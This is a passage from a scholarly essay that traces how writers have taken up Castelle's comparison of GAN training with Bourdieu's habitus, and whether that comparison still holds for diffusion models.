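Few writers have made much use of Castelle's comparison, and most references to the paper are bibliography entries. Valderrama Barragán comes closest to using the comparison, citing Castelle just after a passage on how the two networks interact. The essay then turns to fake faces online and doesn't return to Bourdieu.

One response to fake faces is software that detects them, and Valderrama Barragán observes that a GAN already contains such a detector in its second network. But in practice, anyone who obtains a copy of a good detector can train a new generator against it.

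Valderrama Barragán is also not keen on teaching people to spot generated faces by looking for mismatched ears, and suggests that people stop treating a picture as evidence that someone exists. In 2022, for instance, Russian troll-farm accounts used generated faces for invented Ukrainian columnists who described their country as a failed state. Bourdieu's theory is better at explaining why a columnist's portrait makes readers trust a stranger than how two networks produced the portrait.

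Carah, Angus and Burgess list Castelle's paper in the references of a 2022 article on machine vision and Instagram. They built a system that sorted 13,000 images from Splendour in the Grass, an Australian music festival, without giving it categories in advance. They were interested in how people's posts train a platform's algorithms, which then affect what people do and post. If festivalgoers learn that pictures taken beside a sponsor's artwork do well, and take more of them, the next system trains on images of a festival that has changed. A GAN has no such loop, because its training photographs stay the same. For a theory of how societies reproduce themselves, this loop matters more than the contest between networks, because the pupils in Bourdieu's theory grow up to be the next generation's parents and teachers.

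Legal scholarship on deepfakes also cites the paper, in an argument that fairness is a political choice and that classifiers could learn from generated data showing society as it ought to be. In the glasses example, 200 of 1,000 photographs show glasses, so someone who wanted equal numbers would add 600 generated faces with glasses. A generator that matched the original proportions perfectly would have to produce about 3,000 faces to supply those 600, and one that had collapsed to faces without glasses would never supply any. People would also have to decide that equal numbers were the right aim.

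No later paper at the fairness conference is known to have replied to Castelle's paper. This is weak evidence about what the audience thought, since the proceedings included only a page of it.

### Castelle's next steps

Castelle took the questions further in *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning*, a collection he edited with Jonathan Roberge and published in December 2020. Their introduction calls for an "end-to-end" sociology of machine learning. Engineers call a system end-to-end when they train it as a whole, from raw input to final output, instead of building it in separate parts. Roberge and Castelle want sociologists to follow the whole process, from the history of the research through its products to their political effects and back again. The exchange between a generator and a discriminator is a small part of that process.

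*Cultural Gradients and the Sociotechnics of Data*, an essay in the journal *American Literature*, takes up an argument from the introduction. People who worry about AI's harmful effects "downstream" usually look for causes "upstream", in the data or the design. Roberge and Castelle object that such explanations tend to sustain "largely (if unconsciously) a positivist project", roughly one that treats society as a set of measurable causes and effects.

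The engineering professors are a good test of this objection. Upstream explanation is useful here because it separates the universities' part in the missing faces from the network's. But it leaves out how the generated images may in turn affect universities, since some of the people who see them later sit on hiring committees.

The collection is also cited more widely as a general reference. McKelvey et al. (2024), for example, cite it with three other works on critical AI studies in a special issue on AI and publicity, but don't discuss it.

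Castelle wrote another chapter of the book with the philosopher Tyler Reigeluth. That chapter, *What Kind of Learning Is Machine Learning?* (Reigeluth and Castelle 2020), takes up for machine learning in general the question that the comparison had raised for GANs. In *Play It Again*, Reigeluth (2023) says the chapter was about what a theory of learning could or should be for machine learning, then turns to what people expect of machines that learn.

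Reigeluth contrasts the ideal of automation, in which a good machine works by itself and replaces a person, with that of play, in which people engage with a machine without knowing exactly how things will turn out. Much of the article is about how automation came to seem the natural ideal. In revolutionary France, Gaspard de Prony split the calculation of logarithm tables into simple steps for human workers, so the job was already mechanical when Charles Babbage later tried to build machines for such work. Similarly, an art critic's work had to be reduced to a single question, whether a picture came from the training set, before the discriminator could take it over.

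Reigeluth's examples also include Mechanical Turk, the Amazon marketplace where Jain and colleagues hired their raters. Amazon calls the jobs there "Human Intelligence Tasks", but Reigeluth argues that the intelligence for sale lies in the workers' combined answers, not in any one worker's clicks. The study of professors' faces fits this argument well, since its figures are based on majority votes. The platform is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside, and Reigeluth suggests that machine intelligence may be only as good as the hidden labour behind it.

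Reigeluth also distinguishes convergent play, which closes off unforeseen interactions, from divergent play, which opens them up. GAN training looks convergent, because the best the generator can do is reproduce a distribution that was fixed before training began. People's later use of the generator may be divergent.

### Imagination instead of upbringing

De Freitas (2026), in *Algorithmic Creativity, Deception, and Delirium*, offers a rival reading of the same training and does not cite Castelle. The reading draws on the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze, who in a 1953 book on David Hume described thought as containing a kind of delirium, in which the imagination runs ahead and perception constantly corrects it. De Freitas finds this pattern in a GAN, where the generator invents and the discriminator corrects. The random numbers are central to the account because they let accident and absurdity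 into the learning.

This reading deals with novelty more directly than habitus does. A face generator's only input is random numbers, so a theory that begins with accident suits it rather well.

De Freitas's technical claims are less reliable. De Freitas writes that the noise randomly selects some of the pixels, and that without it the networks would overfit. But the generator makes the whole picture from the random numbers, which allow variety but do not prevent copying. De Freitas also describes the two networks as eventually agreeing that an image is good enough, but a discriminator that gives every picture 0.5 cannot distinguish real pictures from generated ones.

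De Freitas is more convincing on composite portraits. Francis Galton, the Victorian eugenicist, lined up photographs by the eyes and merged them to show supposed types, such as the criminal. The media theorist Wendy Chun mentions GAN faces while warning that averaging erases diversity, and De Freitas replies that a GAN does not average. The glasses example supports this. An average of those photographs would have a faint shadow of glasses around every pair of eyes, whereas a GAN either draws glasses or leaves them out.

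Chun's worry still applies in another form, though, because a generator can erase people from a whole set of pictures without blurring any single face, as happened with the professors. De Freitas deliberately sets aside bias in the data to concentrate on the mechanism, so the Deleuzian account does little to explain whose faces go missing.

It also leaves out the market. De Freitas discusses *Edmond de Belamy*, a blurry portrait that the art collective Obvious made with a GAN trained on 15,000 paintings. Obvious put the GAN formula in the corner as a signature, and Christie's sold the work in 2018 for $433,000. Unlike the formula or the delirium, Bourdieu's idea of a field helps explain the price, because it draws attention to the auction house's standing and the prestige of being first.

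Such a mixture of theories is normal for the subject. Solaroli and Garzonio (2026), in *A Sociological Eye on AI*, describe recent social science on generative AI as fragmented and still "pre-paradigmatic", meaning researchers have not settled on a common framework. Castelle's comparison was also at a disadvantage because GANs would soon no longer be the leading technique.

### The rise and displacement of GANs

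GANs had one near contemporary, the variational autoencoder of 2013. It also uses two networks, but they cooperate instead of competing, with one compressing a picture and the other reconstructing it. A timeline in *Artistic Strategies to Guide Neural Networks* (2023) shows GANs dominating image generation for most of the following decade.

Faces made by GANs reached a wide public in February 2019, when NVIDIA's researchers released the code for StyleGAN. Phillip Wang, an engineer at Uber, used it to make This Person Does Not Exist, a website that shows a new artificial face each time a visitor reloads it. Millions of people visited. According to Valderrama Barragán, Wang mainly wanted to warn the public about what the technology could do, but he also wanted to persuade some friends to join in AI research. Valderrama Barragán thinks such warnings also advertise the technique. The site's many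 imitations, which show nonexistent cats, maps and rental flats, support that view.

Castelle spoke in Barcelona eleven months after the website appeared, when GANs still looked like the future. That autumn, *GAN Special Issue!*, from the AI newsletter The Batch, described the period as the "early days of practical GAN applications" and predicted that GANs would transform photo editing and make special effects cheaper. It also reported progress on controlling the results with instructions such as "add a pair of glasses to this face".

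Image generators did go on to change photo editing, but much of that change came from diffusion models. RunwayML, which ran a popular web-based toolset for artists, announced that it was dropping its GAN tools in favour of diffusion. The artist Eryk Salvaggio regrets the decision in Cybernetic Forests' *What was the GAN?* because GANs gave artists more control and more room for craft. In 2019 he had made pictures with a GAN trained on an archive of flowers and dancers. An artist who chooses the archive decides what the discriminator will learn to classify as real. Artists can adapt diffusion models to their own pictures too, but they usually start with a model already trained on millions of other people's.

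Researchers continued to work on GANs. The research list *‘GAN’ directory* includes papers from 2024 on sharpening low-resolution images and animating talking heads. It also lists several hybrids from 2023 that combine adversarial training with diffusion, including one called "You Forward Once". An ordinary diffusion model is slow because it removes noise in many small steps. Engineers train a hybrid to do this in one step or a few, with a discriminator helping to keep the results sharp. By 2026, De Freitas was calling GANs "historically significant" and treating them as a case study.

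### What needs a second network

The change of technique raises the question of how much of Castelle's comparison depends on having two competing networks. To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a photograph and a network estimates the noise. Suppose a pixel's brightness is 0.60 and the program raises it to 0.85. If the network estimates the noise at 0.20 instead of 0.25, its error is 0.05, and training adjusts the network to reduce such errors. Training doesn't need a discriminator because the program added the noise, so the correct value is available to check each estimate against.

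Most of the likeness to habitus also holds for diffusion models. A trained diffusion model produces new pictures within learned limits and keeps no record of its training. It picks up existing divisions from the photographs it was trained on and, if it draws from written prompts, from the captions people gave them. Other writers have applied habitus to algorithms without relying on GANs. The 2021 study of Google's image search did so, and *Digital Habitus or Personalization without Personality* applies the idea to systems that tailor what people see online.

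For *Distinction*, Bourdieu used a statistical method that turns a table of people and their preferences into a map, on which people with similar tastes lie close together. Many machine-learning systems also place similar things near each other in a mathematical space, and neither they nor Bourdieu's method needs an opponent to do this.

Unlike a GAN, a diffusion model learns directly from photographs rather than through a second network's responses. Nothing in its basic training corresponds to the child who learns about class from approving and disapproving looks, and the standard it is trained to meet does not change as it improves. The argument that a GAN's training is itself social therefore depends on the second network, and does not apply to most of the image generators people now use.

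The comparison with unequal schools may fit diffusion models better than GANs. If a fifth of the photographs show glasses, about a fifth of the noise-removal training examples will too, whatever the model currently draws. A GAN that stops drawing glasses may get no usable correction, but a diffusion model keeps training on them. It should therefore be more likely to pass on the 80/20 split than to exaggerate it, and in that respect it is closer to Bourdieu's schools. Rare faces can still drop out when the model generates images, because common settings reduce variety to match the prompt more closely.

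The hybrids restore a weaker form of the exchange between networks. A hybrid usually begins with a diffusion model that can already generate images, and the discriminator only helps refine a faster version of it.

Some image generators also learn from human raters, whom Goodfellow likened to art teachers. The raters' approval affects what the model produces, as a discriminator's scores do in a GAN, but raters have tastes they acquired at home and at school. Bourdieu would ask who they are, how much the company pays them, and whether people who grew up visiting museums prefer different pictures from people who didn't.
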